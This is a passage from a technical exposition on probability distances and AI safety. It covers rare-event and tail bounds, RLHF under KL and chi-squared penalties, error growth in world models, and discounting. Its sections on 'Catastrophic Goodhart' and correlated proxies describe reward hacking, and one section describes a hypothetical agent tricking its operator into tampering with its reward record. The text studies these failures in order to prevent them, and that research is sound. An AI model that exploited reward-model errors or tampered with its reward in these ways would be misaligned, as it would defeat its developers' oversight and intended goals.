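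Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, explain that KL is only the mean of the log-ratio log(P/Q), while rare events depend on all its moments. Knowing the Rényi divergence at every order amounts to knowing those moments. They also argue that a bounded ratio is often an untenable assumption. Their example is a model fitted to the failure times of 124 lithium-ion batteries, very few of which failed early. Near time zero, the fitted density falls towards zero as a power of time. If the real density falls more slowly, very early failures are more common than predicted, and the ratio has no upper limit. A stress test that assumes a bounded ratio would exclude this error, though a battery engineer should worry about it.

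Dupuis and colleagues show that if KL(P||Q) exceeds log(1/q), the upper bound is 1 and therefore useless. For a nominal probability of one in a billion, that threshold is 20.7 nats, a divergence large enough for the catastrophe to be certain.

### How heavy the tail can be

So far, the catastrophe has been a single event. But many losses have no natural cut-off. For these, the risk of an enormous loss depends on how quickly the probability of a loss above x falls as x grows. A distribution has a power-law tail if this probability falls roughly as x^(−β), where β is the tail index. A smaller β means enormous losses are more common.

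Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, work out the worst case for each large x among all distributions within a given radius of the model. The Wasserstein result follows from the same argument as for a single catastrophe. Moving probability p out to a distance x costs about p times x, so a radius r pays for p = r/x. More generally, if the ground metric between losses x and y is |x^s − y^s|, the worst-case tail is

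r × x^(−s)

for any model whose own tail index is above s. The model's tail index has dropped out completely. A model that predicts extreme losses with a tail of x^(−10) gets the same worst case as one with a tail of x^(−2).

For f-divergences, the model's tail remains in the answer. Let q_x be the model's probability of a loss above x. If φ(t)/t grows without limit, the worst case for large x is approximately

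φ⁻¹( r / q_x ) × q_x

where φ⁻¹ is the inverse of φ for ratios above 1. If φ(t)/t levels off instead, as it does for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the worst-case probability approaches a positive constant and never falls to zero. TV behaves in the same way. For a model with tail x^(−β), the results are:

| Distance | Worst-case probability of a loss above a large x |
|---|---|
| TV | r |
| KL(P‖Q) | r / (β log x) |
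| W1 | r / x |
| Chi-squared | √r × x^(−β/2) |
| Rényi, order α | a constant × x^(−β(α−1)/α) |
| Max-divergence | e^r × x^(−β) |

Under KL, the worst-case tail falls only with the logarithm of x, so a loss a million times larger can be almost as likely. Chi-squared halves the tail index β, which makes its worst case lighter than W1's when β is above 2 and heavier when it is below 2. W1 is therefore not always the more cautious choice, even though its worst case doesn't depend on what the model predicts about extremes.

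These are worst cases for each x separately. A distribution within W1 distance r of the model need not have a tail of r/x at every x. A regulator who cares about one threshold can use the figure for that threshold, but adding up the worst cases over all thresholds would exaggerate the expected loss.

Birghila and colleagues apply their method to 2,167 Danish fire insurance claims from 1980 to 1990, each above one million kroner. They fit a power-law tail to the largest 5% of claims, which are above 9.97 million, and estimate a tail index of 2.03. Their Wasserstein ball has s = 1.5 and a radius of 3.2, the distance between the fitted distribution and the data. Their other ball uses the Hellinger divergence of order 2.86, a rescaled form of the Rényi divergence, and has an estimated radius of 0.01.

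Both worst cases are only slightly more pessimistic than the ordinary 95% confidence interval for the fitted tail, and the Wasserstein one is higher. Solving their equations for a claim above 100 million kroner gives a probability of about 0.0009 in the fitted model, 0.003 in the Hellinger worst case and 0.006 in the Wasserstein one. For large enough claims, the Hellinger worst case becomes the higher one, because it falls as about x^(−1.3) while the Wasserstein one falls as x^(−1.5).

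The modest gap is reassuring about fire insurance, where there were over 2,000 claims to fit, but it is weaker evidence about catastrophes without such a record. Choosing s also requires judgement, because the data don't determine it. However, Birghila and colleagues found that the results were fairly stable across values of s and that estimating the radius accurately mattered more.

### The average loss in the worst cases

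Insurers and banks often summarise severe outcomes by the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss in the worst fraction t of cases. With t = 0.01, it is the average over the worst 1%. At t = 1 it is the ordinary average. A convenient formula is

CVaR_t(P) = min over z of { z + E_P[ max(loss − z, 0) ] / t }

The best z is the loss that only a fraction t of cases exceed, and the second term adds the average excess above it.

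This formula turns the earlier guarantees for averages into guarantees for CVaR. For any fixed z, the function max(loss − z, 0) has no steeper slope than the loss itself, so its averages under P and Q differ by at most L × W1, where L is the loss's maximum slope. Dividing by t, and noting that the result holds for every z, gives

| CVaR_t(P) − CVaR_t(Q) | ≤ L × W1(P, Q) / t

If the loss lies between 0 and B, the same steps with the TV guarantee give

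| CVaR_t(P) − CVaR_t(Q) | ≤ B × TV(P, Q) / t

Both bounds grow in proportion to 1/t, where t is the fraction of worst outcomes being averaged. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1,000 euros and TV is 0.01. The ordinary average is off by at most 10 euros, but the average of the worst 10% can be off by 100 euros. For the worst 1% the limit is 1,000 euros, the full range of losses, so the bound gives no information. A W1 of 10 euros between the loss distributions gives the same three limits. If losses have no maximum, the W1 limit keeps growing as t shrinks, reaching 10,000 euros for the worst 0.1%.

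Both bounds are tight. If the model predicts no loss and the truth is a loss of B with probability 0.01, the TV bound is exact for every t of at least 0.01. The W1 bound is exact when every true loss in the worst fraction t exceeds its predicted value by W1/t and the other predictions are correct. When t is small, this error is much larger than the average displacement W1, because all of the displacement falls on those worst cases.

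Max-divergence again behaves differently. If it is at most r, then

CVaR_t(P) ≤ CVaR_u(Q), where u = t × e^(−r)

With r = 0.01, the worst 1% of real cases are on average no worse than the worst 0.99% of cases the model predicts. The bound doesn't require a maximum loss or maximum slope, and it doesn't get weaker for small fractions of cases.

### When the optimiser chooses the worst case

So far, P has been the true distribution, set by nature somewhere within the radius. When developers fine-tune a language model under a KL penalty, P is instead the tuned model's distribution over texts, which an optimiser chooses, and Q is the original model's distribution. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is fitted to human judgements, so the optimiser may shift P towards texts whose reward is mistakenly high.

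Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely in this setting. They name the failure after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Their theorem covers rewards that are heavy-tailed under Q, meaning the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential. For these rewards, as for losses in the variational bound, given any reward level and any KL radius above zero, some P within that radius of Q has an average reward above that level.

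The proof constructs P by raising the total probability of rewards above t to c/t and scaling down the rest. These rewards contribute at least c to the average. The KL divergence is about c/t times the logarithm of one over their original total probability. For a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t increases.

Suppose the original probability of a reward above t is 1/t², and c is 1,000. If t is a million, P gives rewards above a million a probability of 0.001, and its KL divergence from the original distribution is about 0.02 nats. If t is a billion, the divergence falls to about 0.00003 nats. The average reward rises by at least about 1,000 in both cases. If the original rewards followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 1,000 would require a divergence of 500,000 nats.

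This is a catastrophe only if the extra reward is worthless. Suppose the reward is U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V is light-tailed, its average under P approaches its average under Q as KL goes to zero. A heavy-tailed error therefore allows policies with arbitrarily high reward and almost no gain in utility. The result for abstract distributions also applies to language models, because a model generates text one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text.

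They also prove that if utility V and error X are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit and the reward has a continuous distribution, then the optimal policy's utility grows without limit as developers relax the KL penalty. This can fail without independence. In one of their examples, the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility, but it is only present when utility is between −1 and 1. Selecting for extremely high reward then selects texts with large errors, and their utility is at most about 1.

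The theorem shows that bad policies exist within the KL limit, but Kwa and colleagues say that whether training finds them depends on the training dynamics. They think training is likely to find them when developers hold KL to a fixed limit, because making rare errors more extreme then raises reward while adding little KL. Capping the reward would prevent the unbounded case. But if the real stakes are heavy-tailed, as in stock trading, a cap makes the system ignore the largest gains and losses.

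### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by the language model Llama 7B-chat. Most of the distributions looked approximately normal, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

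Since random samples rarely reach the extremes, they also searched for token sequences that Starling rated as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama's log-probability of producing it was about −1,340. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02, whereas the theorem describes enormous gains with very little KL.

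This is decent evidence that catastrophic Goodhart wasn't happening in these two models, but it doesn't show that their errors are harmless. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and earlier experiments had found that optimising too much against small reward models reduces true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error and the utility are dependent, which would make even light-tailed errors dangerous. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

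### Chi-squared penalties

Chi-squared offers a guarantee that KL can't match for heavy tails. For any function f with standard deviation σ under Q,

| E_P[f] − E_Q[f] | ≤ σ × √χ²(P||Q)

The bound follows from writing the difference as the sum of (P(x) − Q(x)) × (f(x) − E_Q[f]), multiplying and dividing each term by √Q(x), and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The function f must have finite variance under Q, but it does not need a maximum or an exponentially small tail.

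In the example with tail 1/t², the manipulation with almost no KL divergence has a chi-squared divergence of about a million, whether t is a million or a billion, so a chi-squared penalty would discourage it. For tails heavier than 1/t², the variance is infinite and the chi-squared divergence also goes to zero as t grows, so a higher-order Rényi penalty would help only while the mean is finite.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this inequality to limit reward hacking, in which a system scores well on an imperfect proxy reward and badly on the true one. They call a proxy reasonable if it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under that policy. The true reward's improvement is then at least

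( proxy improvement − √( (1 − ρ²) × χ² ) ) / ρ

The proxy is a mixture of the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder, and the chi-squared inequality limits how much the remainder can contribute. If the expression in brackets is positive, the true reward has improved. But checking whether it is positive requires an estimate of ρ, and therefore some knowledge of the true reward.

The chi-squared in this formula compares occupancy measures, which record how often each policy reaches a situation and takes an action there. RLHF usually compares only the probabilities of actions. The difference matters in one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, where a controller that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

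The experiments tested penalties on actions and on occupancy measures, each with KL and chi-squared, in five environments, using the best penalty strength for each method. In the glucose simulation, the base policy had a true reward of −72,600, and optimising the proxy without a penalty lowered it to −599,000. A KL penalty on actions gave −73,400. On occupancy measures, KL gave −48,900 and chi-squared −47,600. Most of the improvement over the KL penalty on actions thus came from penalising occupancy measures instead, and switching from KL to chi-squared added little.

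Elsewhere, the results for chi-squared were mixed. It did clearly better than KL in a small grid world (9.17 against 7.07) and slightly worse in a pandemic simulation. For a language model, it reached 16.94 against 16.81 for KL, a difference smaller than the variation between KL training runs. Chi-squared was more consistent across runs and worked over a wider range of penalty strengths. The wider range may matter more in practice than a slightly higher score, because developers can't tune the penalty to a true reward they can't observe.

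*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) combines chi-squared and KL penalties for models that learn from a fixed set of human preferences, and argues that this makes the result insensitive to overoptimisation. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) also considers KL insufficiently robust and extends the theory to f-divergences. But according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF implementations still used KL as of 2026, and many alternative penalties had appeared in one generation of models and disappeared in the next.

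## How prediction errors build up over time and what discounting hides

Most world models predict one step at a time. To evaluate a long plan, a planner feeds each predicted state back into the model to get the next one, sometimes thousands of times. Developers mainly test single steps, so they need to know how much a small one-step error can grow over a plan. The earlier limit on total variation (TV) over repeated uses of a model assumed independent uses, but each step of a plan depends on the steps before it.

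Many of the results concern discounted losses. A planner multiplies the loss at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is below 1, and adds up the products. If each step's loss is between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999.

### The simulation lemma

Suppose that in every situation, the TV between the predicted and true distributions of the next state is at most e. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits the error in a policy's predicted discounted loss:

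error ≤ γe / (1 − γ)²

To prove the lemma, let E be the largest error for any starting state. In the first step, the model puts at most e of the probability on the wrong states. The future loss from a wrong state can differ from that of the correct state by up to 1/(1 − γ), so this adds at most γe/(1 − γ) to the error. Errors from the second step onwards add at most γE. So E ≤ γe/(1 − γ) + γE, and solving for E gives the lemma. If the model's predicted loss for a single step is also wrong by up to c, this adds at most c/(1 − γ) to the error.

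With e = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 9.9, and the largest possible loss is 100. With γ = 0.999, the bound is 999 out of 1,000, so it rules out almost nothing, and with γ = 0.9999 it is ten times the largest possible loss. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the problem to the recursion, which lets the model misplace another e of the probability at every step, even after the misplaced total has passed 100%.

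### The tight bound

Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, the probability on which the model and reality still agree. Start both in the same state. While they agree, the best coupling of their next states keeps them together with probability at least 1 − e. After t steps, they therefore still agree with probability at least

(1 − e)^t

This is the same formula as for independent uses, although the steps now depend on each other. With e = 0.001, the overlap is at least 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

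The losses cancel wherever the two agree, so the expected losses at step t differ by at most 1 − (1 − e)^t. Multiplying by γ^t and adding up over all steps gives

error ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e))

| γ | Largest possible loss | Simulation lemma | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 | 500 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 99,990 | 9,091 |

All rows use e = 0.001. Over a fixed number of steps H without discounting, the older method gives eH(H − 1)/2 and the overlap method gives H − (1 − (1 − e)^H)/e. For 1,000 steps, these are about 500 and 368.

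Lobel and Parr use a two-state example to show that no smaller bound is possible. The states could be those of a pump that either works, with a loss of 0 per step, or has broken down permanently, with a loss of 1 per step. The model predicts that a working pump will never break down, but in reality it breaks down with probability 0.001 per step. (Lobel and Parr put the breakdown in the model instead of in reality, which gives the same error.) At γ = 0.99, the predicted loss is 0 and the true loss is 9.0. The whole error comes from the broken state, which is absorbing, meaning that the pump can never leave it. The model includes this state but assigns zero probability to entering it from the working state. The worst case for a given one-step TV is therefore an irreversible failure that the model doesn't predict.

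*Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives an exact formula that explains the gap between 9.9 and 9.0. When the model gets each step's loss right, the total error is γ/(1 − γ) times the average one-step error in predicted future loss. The average is over the situations the policy actually visits, weighted toward earlier visits. The one-step error is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 while the pump works and zero after it breaks down. At γ = 0.99, the pump spends 91% of its discounted time working, so the total error is 99 × 0.1 × 0.91 = 9.0. The simulation lemma is the same calculation with 100% in place of 91%, which gives 9.9.

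Two methods can avoid some of this growth. The first uses branched rollouts, which are short simulated runs that start from states reached in reality. Fan and Ramadge (2020) prove in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that these reduce the error, which grows with the length of the simulated part. This helps a system learn a good policy, but a run of 20 steps can't reveal a failure that takes 1,000 steps to appear. The second method skips the simulation and predicts the final result directly. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* shows that the 2e rule then applies to the error in that prediction, however many steps the plan has.

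### How the dynamics magnify small errors

Total variation counts a predicted state as either right or wrong, so an error can't get worse once it has happened. Wasserstein distance measures how far off the prediction is, so an error can shrink or grow. If a model misplaces a marble in a bowl by a millimetre, the error shrinks as the marble rolls to the bottom, but a tiny error in the position of a pencil balanced on its tip soon becomes large. The slope K of the dynamics measures this effect. If two copies of a system receive the same action, they are at most K times as far apart after one step as they were before it.

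Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use the slope to bound the error over several steps. Let Δ be the largest W1 between the predicted and true next states, in any situation. For a fixed sequence of n actions,

W1 after n steps ≤ Δ × (1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1))

At each step, the existing error grows by a factor of at most K, because the model starts from a slightly wrong state. The model then adds a new error of at most Δ. The triangle inequality combines the two, and repeating the argument n times gives the sum. With a one-step error of 1 mm, the bounds are:

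| Slope K | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 9.9 mm | 10 mm |
| 1 | 10 mm | 50 mm | 100 mm |
| 1.1 | 16 mm | 1.16 m | 138 m |

Raising the slope from 0.9 to 1.1 thus makes the 50-step bound more than 100 times larger. For a linear, deterministic model, these figures are exact in the worst case. For other models, they can be far too high. Asadi and colleagues describe a robot on a grid with walls. K is 2 in this example because two robots on neighbouring squares that receive the same command can end up two squares apart if a wall blocks one of them. After 50 steps, the formula gives a bound of about 10¹⁵ times the one-step error, though no two squares on the grid are anywhere near that far apart.

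The slope in the formula can be either the model's or reality's, whichever is smaller. Two recent papers apply the same sum to models that predict in a latent space, which is a compressed description that the system learns. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the slope of the true dynamics, and *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) uses the slope of the learned dynamics. Measuring distance in a latent space raises the ground-metric problem again, because a safe state and a fatal one may have nearly the same description.

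The safety-margin inequality from the Wasserstein section turns these errors into probabilities. Suppose the model predicts that a drone will be at least 0.5 m from every obstacle at step 50. If the one-step error is 1 mm and K is 0.9, the true probability of a collision at that step is at most 0.0099/0.5, or about 2%. The bound rises to 10% if K is 1. If K is 1.1, the bound is above 100% and therefore useless.

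For discounted losses with slope L, Asadi and colleagues prove

error ≤ γLΔ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γK))

This requires γK to be below 1, because otherwise the errors grow faster than the discounting shrinks them. At γ = 0.99, K has to be below about 1.01. If K is 1.1, γ has to be below 0.91, and a loss 50 steps away then counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. (If no two states are more than a distance D apart, the error can't exceed LD/(1 − γ) for any K, but that limit doesn't depend on the model's accuracy.)

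### Training in imagination

Some AI systems learn entirely from runs that a learned model generates. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, extend the bound to this case, in which the system also learns the reward and the policy reacts to the state. An error in the state now leads to a different action, which can add to the error. The condition becomes

γ × L_f × (1 + L_π) < 1

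where L_f is the slope of the dynamics with respect to state and action together, and L_π is the slope of the policy.

The condition is pessimistic because it assumes that the policy's reactions always increase the error. Suppose a position x becomes 1.1x + a after action a, and the policy corrects it with a = −0.5x. Each step then multiplies the position by 0.6, so errors die out quickly. But L_f is 1.1 and L_π is 0.5, so the condition assumes that errors grow by a factor of 1.65 per step, and the bound only applies if γ is below 0.61.

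Timor and colleagues tested the bound on 525 simulated configurations with deterministic dynamics. It held in all of them, and in a few it was almost exact. But the median bound was about 29 times the actual error in one set of tests and 286 times in the other. They suggest learning representations in which the slopes are small, but note that this may increase the one-step error. It is not yet known what happens when the condition fails.

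A low slope is also a demanding assumption near a catastrophe. Fan and Ramadge point out that a slight push to a robot's leg can make it fall and lose reward for a long time afterwards. The total future loss can therefore jump between two almost identical states, even if the loss at each step changes smoothly. *Dual-Frontier* requires the predicted future loss to have a finite slope before converting a W1 error into an error in value. With γ = 0.99, the future loss jumps from near 0 to 100 at the edge of an absorbing failure, so a W1 error of a millimetre per step gives no guarantee there without a safety margin.

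### A catastrophe at step 1,000

Discounting keeps these sums finite by giving almost no weight to distant events. Suppose a plan leads with certainty to an irreversible catastrophe at step 1,000, with a loss of 1 per step from then on, and the model predicts no loss at all. At γ = 0.99, the error in discounted loss is

0.99^1000 / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 0.004

out of a possible 100. The TV over whole histories is 1, because the model gives zero probability to something that is certain to happen. A planner with this discount factor would accept the catastrophe even if it knew about it, as long as the plan saved a loss of 0.005 in the first step.

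If each step takes a tenth of a second, step 1,000 is only 100 seconds away. Discounting halves the weight of a loss every 69 steps, or about every seven seconds.

A low average one-step error can also hide the catastrophe. The model's prediction is completely wrong at the step that leads to failure, where the one-step TV is 1, but that step gets less than one two-millionth of the total weight in a discounted average over visited situations. A small uniform radius e in the simulation lemma would rule out such an error, because it covers every situation.

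Delgrange and colleagues define a discounted probability of reaching a set of failure states, in which a failure at step t counts as γ^t instead of 1. As γ approaches 1, this approaches the true probability of ever reaching failure. But no single value of γ is close enough to 1 for every system, because the failure could always come later. Here are the discounted probabilities for two failures that are both certain to happen eventually:

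| γ | Failure exactly at step 1,000 | Pump with a 0.001 chance of failure per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

### Distances that shrink with time

Some distances build the discount into the comparison of histories. For example, the distance between two histories that first differ at step t can be γ^t, so histories that agree for a long time are close, whatever happens afterwards. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true environment, uses this distance. Its hypotheses are sets of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst case in the set. When each step has finitely many possible actions and observations, a finite set of short histories is enough to come within any chosen distance of every infinite history, which makes the mathematics much easier.

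The Wasserstein distance built on this ground metric has a simple guarantee. Two histories that agree until step t have discounted losses that differ by at most γ^t/(1 − γ), so

error in discounted loss ≤ W1(P, Q) / (1 − γ)

This gives another way to derive the tight bound. If the predicted and real trajectories diverge with probability at most e at each step, W1 is at most γe/(1 − γ(1 − e)), and dividing by 1 − γ gives Lobel and Parr's formula.

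The distance can also certify a probability of catastrophe up to a deadline. Two histories that disagree about whether a catastrophe has happened by step N must first differ at step N or earlier, so they are at least γ^N apart. Therefore

| p − q | ≤ W1(P, Q) / γ^N

where p and q are the true and predicted probabilities of a catastrophe by step N. At γ = 0.99, dividing by γ^N multiplies the distance by 2.7 for a deadline of 100 steps and by about 23,000 for 1,000 steps. To be sure that q is within 0.001 of p over 1,000 steps, W1 would have to be below 0.00000005. Without a deadline there is no guarantee at all. A history in which the catastrophe comes very late is almost at distance zero from one in which it never comes.

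Bisimulation metrics discount in the same way but compare states. The version introduced earlier compares safety labels. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, start from rewards instead:

d(s, s′) = max over actions of { (1 − γ) × difference in reward + γ × W1 between the next states }

where W1 uses d itself as the ground metric. They wanted to replace a strict yes-or-no test of equivalence, under which a tiny change in one probability makes two equivalent states different. With weights of 1 and γ instead of 1 − γ and γ, the optimal values of two states differ by at most their distance, as *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) sets out. To compare a model with reality, Delgrange and colleagues treat the two as parts of one larger system and measure distances between corresponding states.

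The usual way to compute d is to start from zero and apply the formula repeatedly, with each round covering one more future step. Ferns and colleagues show that the error after n rounds is at most γ^n, so at γ = 0.99, 459 rounds are enough for an accuracy of 0.01. A computation that stops there reaches that accuracy, but a difference that first appears at step 1,000 doesn't affect its result.

When γ is 1, the formula can have infinitely many solutions, and the distance may be infinite. In *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026) define the distance uniquely using a game between two players. A challenger picks one of the two states and an action there to expose a difference in reward. A matcher picks an action in the other state and a coupling of the next states. The distance is the total difference in reward over the game when both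 play as well as they can. It is infinite if, for example, the rewards differ by the same amount at every step forever.

That problem doesn't arise if the only reward is a one-off penalty of 1 for entering a catastrophe. The penalty counts at most once in the predicted outcome and once in the true one, so the distance is at most 2. The distance can still be overcautious. If a catastrophe is certain and the model's only error is to place it one step too late, the distance is at its maximum of 2, even though the model gives the right probability of ever reaching the catastrophe.

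### The whole future and any fixed horizon

A predictor that keeps learning may become accurate over time, in a stronger or a weaker sense. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) collects the main results:

- **Strong merging:** given the history so far, the TV between P and Q over the entire remaining future goes to zero.
- **Weak merging:** for each fixed number of steps d, the TV over the next d outcomes goes to zero.

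Both must hold with probability 1 under the true distribution P. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that strong merging happens whenever every event with positive probability under P also has positive probability under Q. A Bayesian predictor meets this condition if the truth is among its candidates. If no catastrophe will ever happen, the predictor's probability for "no catastrophe, ever" goes to 1, although it has only seen a finite history. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1994 that a weaker condition is enough for weak merging. The ratio of Q's probability for the history so far to P's must eventually stop changing from one step to the next.

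A coin with an unknown bias shows the difference. Laplace's rule starts with every bias equally likely. As it sees more tosses, its predicted distribution for the next 10 or 1,000 tosses gets arbitrarily close to the true one. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.3, the long-run share of heads will be exactly 0.3 with probability 1. But Laplace's rule gives that exact value zero probability after any number of tosses, because it spreads probability over a continuum of biases. The TV over the whole future therefore stays at 1, and the rule never merges strongly with the true distribution.

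*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) applies Blackwell and Dubins's theorem to two people whose priors differ but assign zero probability to the same events. Their beliefs about all future events merge, including their beliefs about the long-run share of heads. So two people with different smooth priors over the coin's bias will end up agreeing about the whole future, while both remain at a TV of 1 from the truth. For the same reason, agreement between separately trained models is weak evidence that either is right about the distant future.

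The coin's long-run share of heads may not matter to anyone, but whether a machine eventually fails does. Suppose a machine that has survived t steps fails at the next one with probability 1/(t + 2), and the model predicts that it will never fail. After a million steps without failure, the probability of failure in the next 100 steps is only about one in 10,000, and it keeps falling the longer the machine survives. The model's predictions over any fixed number of steps therefore become nearly correct. But the failure probabilities at each step add up without limit, so the machine is certain to fail eventually, and the model gives that failure a probability of zero.

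A planner with a fixed discount factor γ needs accurate predictions only over a fixed horizon. Events after step N can change its discounted loss by at most a fraction γ^N of the maximum, so the error in its expected loss, as a fraction of the maximum, is at most the total variation distance over the next N steps plus γ^N. In this sense, a discounting planner needs only weak merging rather than strong merging.

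An even weaker notion requires only that the error vanish on average over time. A predictor can satisfy it and still give a probability of 1/2 to something certain at infinitely many steps, if those steps become rare enough. *Learning the ergodic decomposition* (2014) motivates this kind of accuracy with a patient decision-maker who makes one choice per period over a long horizon. That seems fair for recoverable losses, but a single bad prediction at the wrong step can be enough to cause a catastrophe.

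None of these results establishes when a predictor will merge with the truth. The Bayesian predictor in the earlier dam example satisfies Blackwell and Dubins's condition, but it merges only on the day the dam fails.

### An agent that needs accuracy about the whole future

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, use closeness between predicted and true distributions over the whole future in a safety argument. Their agent works in a sealed room with a human operator and tries to maximise only its reward for the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so the agent's rewards for that episode are fixed before its actions can affect the outside world. Gaining power outside therefore wouldn't increase the reward it is trying to maximise.

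The agent has to learn this, though. A wrong world model might imply that the agent could trick the operator into starting something outside the room that later changes the computer's record of the reward. If nobody has ever tampered with the record, such a model can fit the agent's experience as well as a correct one. The researchers call a model benign if, roughly, the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions caused. To favour benign models, they penalise the memory a model uses during an episode, because they expect that tracking both the room and the outside world takes more memory than tracking the room alone.

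This penalty relies on an assumption about accurate models. A model is accurate if, under the agent's own policy, the TV distance between its predictions and the truth over the entire future is at most ε. The assumption is that for small enough ε, every accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true model. Given this, they prove that with a severe enough penalty, the agent very probably uses only benign models from some episode onwards.

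A strict definition of accuracy helps here because the assumption then has to hold for fewer models. A fixed-horizon definition would also count models as accurate if they go wrong only after the horizon, and some of these might be dangerous and use little memory. The proof can use the strict definition because the agent's most probable model merges strongly with the truth when the truth is among its candidates. By contrast, the theorems about the agent's performance need accurate predictions only for one episode at a time.

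The argument is limited because nobody can compute the agent, the theorem doesn't give the number of episodes before the agent becomes safe, and accuracy under the agent's own policy is little evidence of accuracy about actions it never takes. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter offer only indirect evidence for the memory assumption, such as the finding that successful game-playing agents use more memory in larger environments.

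*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes a related agent that relies on several models at once. It defines TV over the next k steps and takes the limit as k grows, which gives the TV over the whole future. Its "merging of top opinions" lemma shows that this distance goes to zero even for the worst of the agent's most probable models. The agent can therefore plan for the worst case among those models and still eventually predict the results of its own policy accurately.

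### The case for and against discounting

The best justification for a discount factor is that the process might end anyway. Lobel and Parr mention the standard interpretation, in which the process enters an absorbing state with probability 1 − γ at every step. If nothing after that point matters, discounting hides nothing, because the discounted probability of catastrophe is the true probability that it happens before the process ends.

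But on this reading, the choice of γ is a factual claim that someone should check. At ten steps per second, γ = 0.99 means the process lasts ten seconds on average. If the real chance of ending is one in a million per step, a catastrophe at step 1,000 should count for 99.9% of an immediate one. The reading also works only if the consequences end with the process, and switching off a controller doesn't undo a chemical leak it caused.

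The second reason to discount is that with γ below 1, the sums converge and the equations have unique solutions. Zurek and colleagues note that researchers often discount for this convenience and not because they have a real preference about time, and that discounting can change the objective to favour short-term rewards. Convergence is a good reason to discount losses that continue forever, but not the probability of ever reaching a catastrophe, which is already between 0 and 1.

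People often care less about later losses, which could also justify discounting. But few people would say that a disaster in two minutes matters less than one in ten seconds. Someone who discounts the future by 1% a year would need a γ of about 0.99999999997 per tenth-of-a-second step, and a catastrophe at step 1,000 would then count almost in full. Whether a later catastrophe should count less at all is a moral question that the choice of distance can't settle.

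A more practical argument for discounting is that it limits reliance on inaccurate predictions. Asadi and colleagues cite research in which a shorter planning horizon made an inaccurate model more useful. If a model's predictions for step 1,000 are close to guesswork, there is good reason not to rely on them. But discounting also makes avoiding a distant danger count for nearly nothing, when the model's inaccuracy means only that the size of the danger is unknown.

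Without discounting, no fixed positive bound on the one-step TV, however small, can certify safety for all time. If the one-step TV can be as large as e > 0, the overlap (1 − e)^t goes to zero as t grows, so the bound doesn't rule out a catastrophe that is certain to happen eventually. The pump example shows that this can occur. A critic of discounting therefore can't set γ to 1 and keep the old guarantee.

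A deadline is a reasonable compromise because it makes clear which events the guarantee doesn't cover, but the guarantee still requires a very accurate model. To keep the probability of catastrophe below RobotCorp's limit of 1 in 40,000 over a million steps (about 28 hours at ten steps per second), the one-step TV would have to be below about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹, even if the model predicted no risk at all.

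A bound on ratios can do better if the risk shrinks over time. Suppose the model's predicted chance of catastrophe at step t is at most h_t in every situation, and these limits add up to one in a million over all steps. If the true chance at each step is never more than twice h_t, the probability of a catastrophe is at most two in a million, however long the system runs. The limits can only have a finite sum if they shrink towards zero, as they might for a machine that finishes its task and shuts down safely. If a system carries the same risk at every step, a catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain, as even a perfect model would predict.

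## From accurate predictions to good decisions

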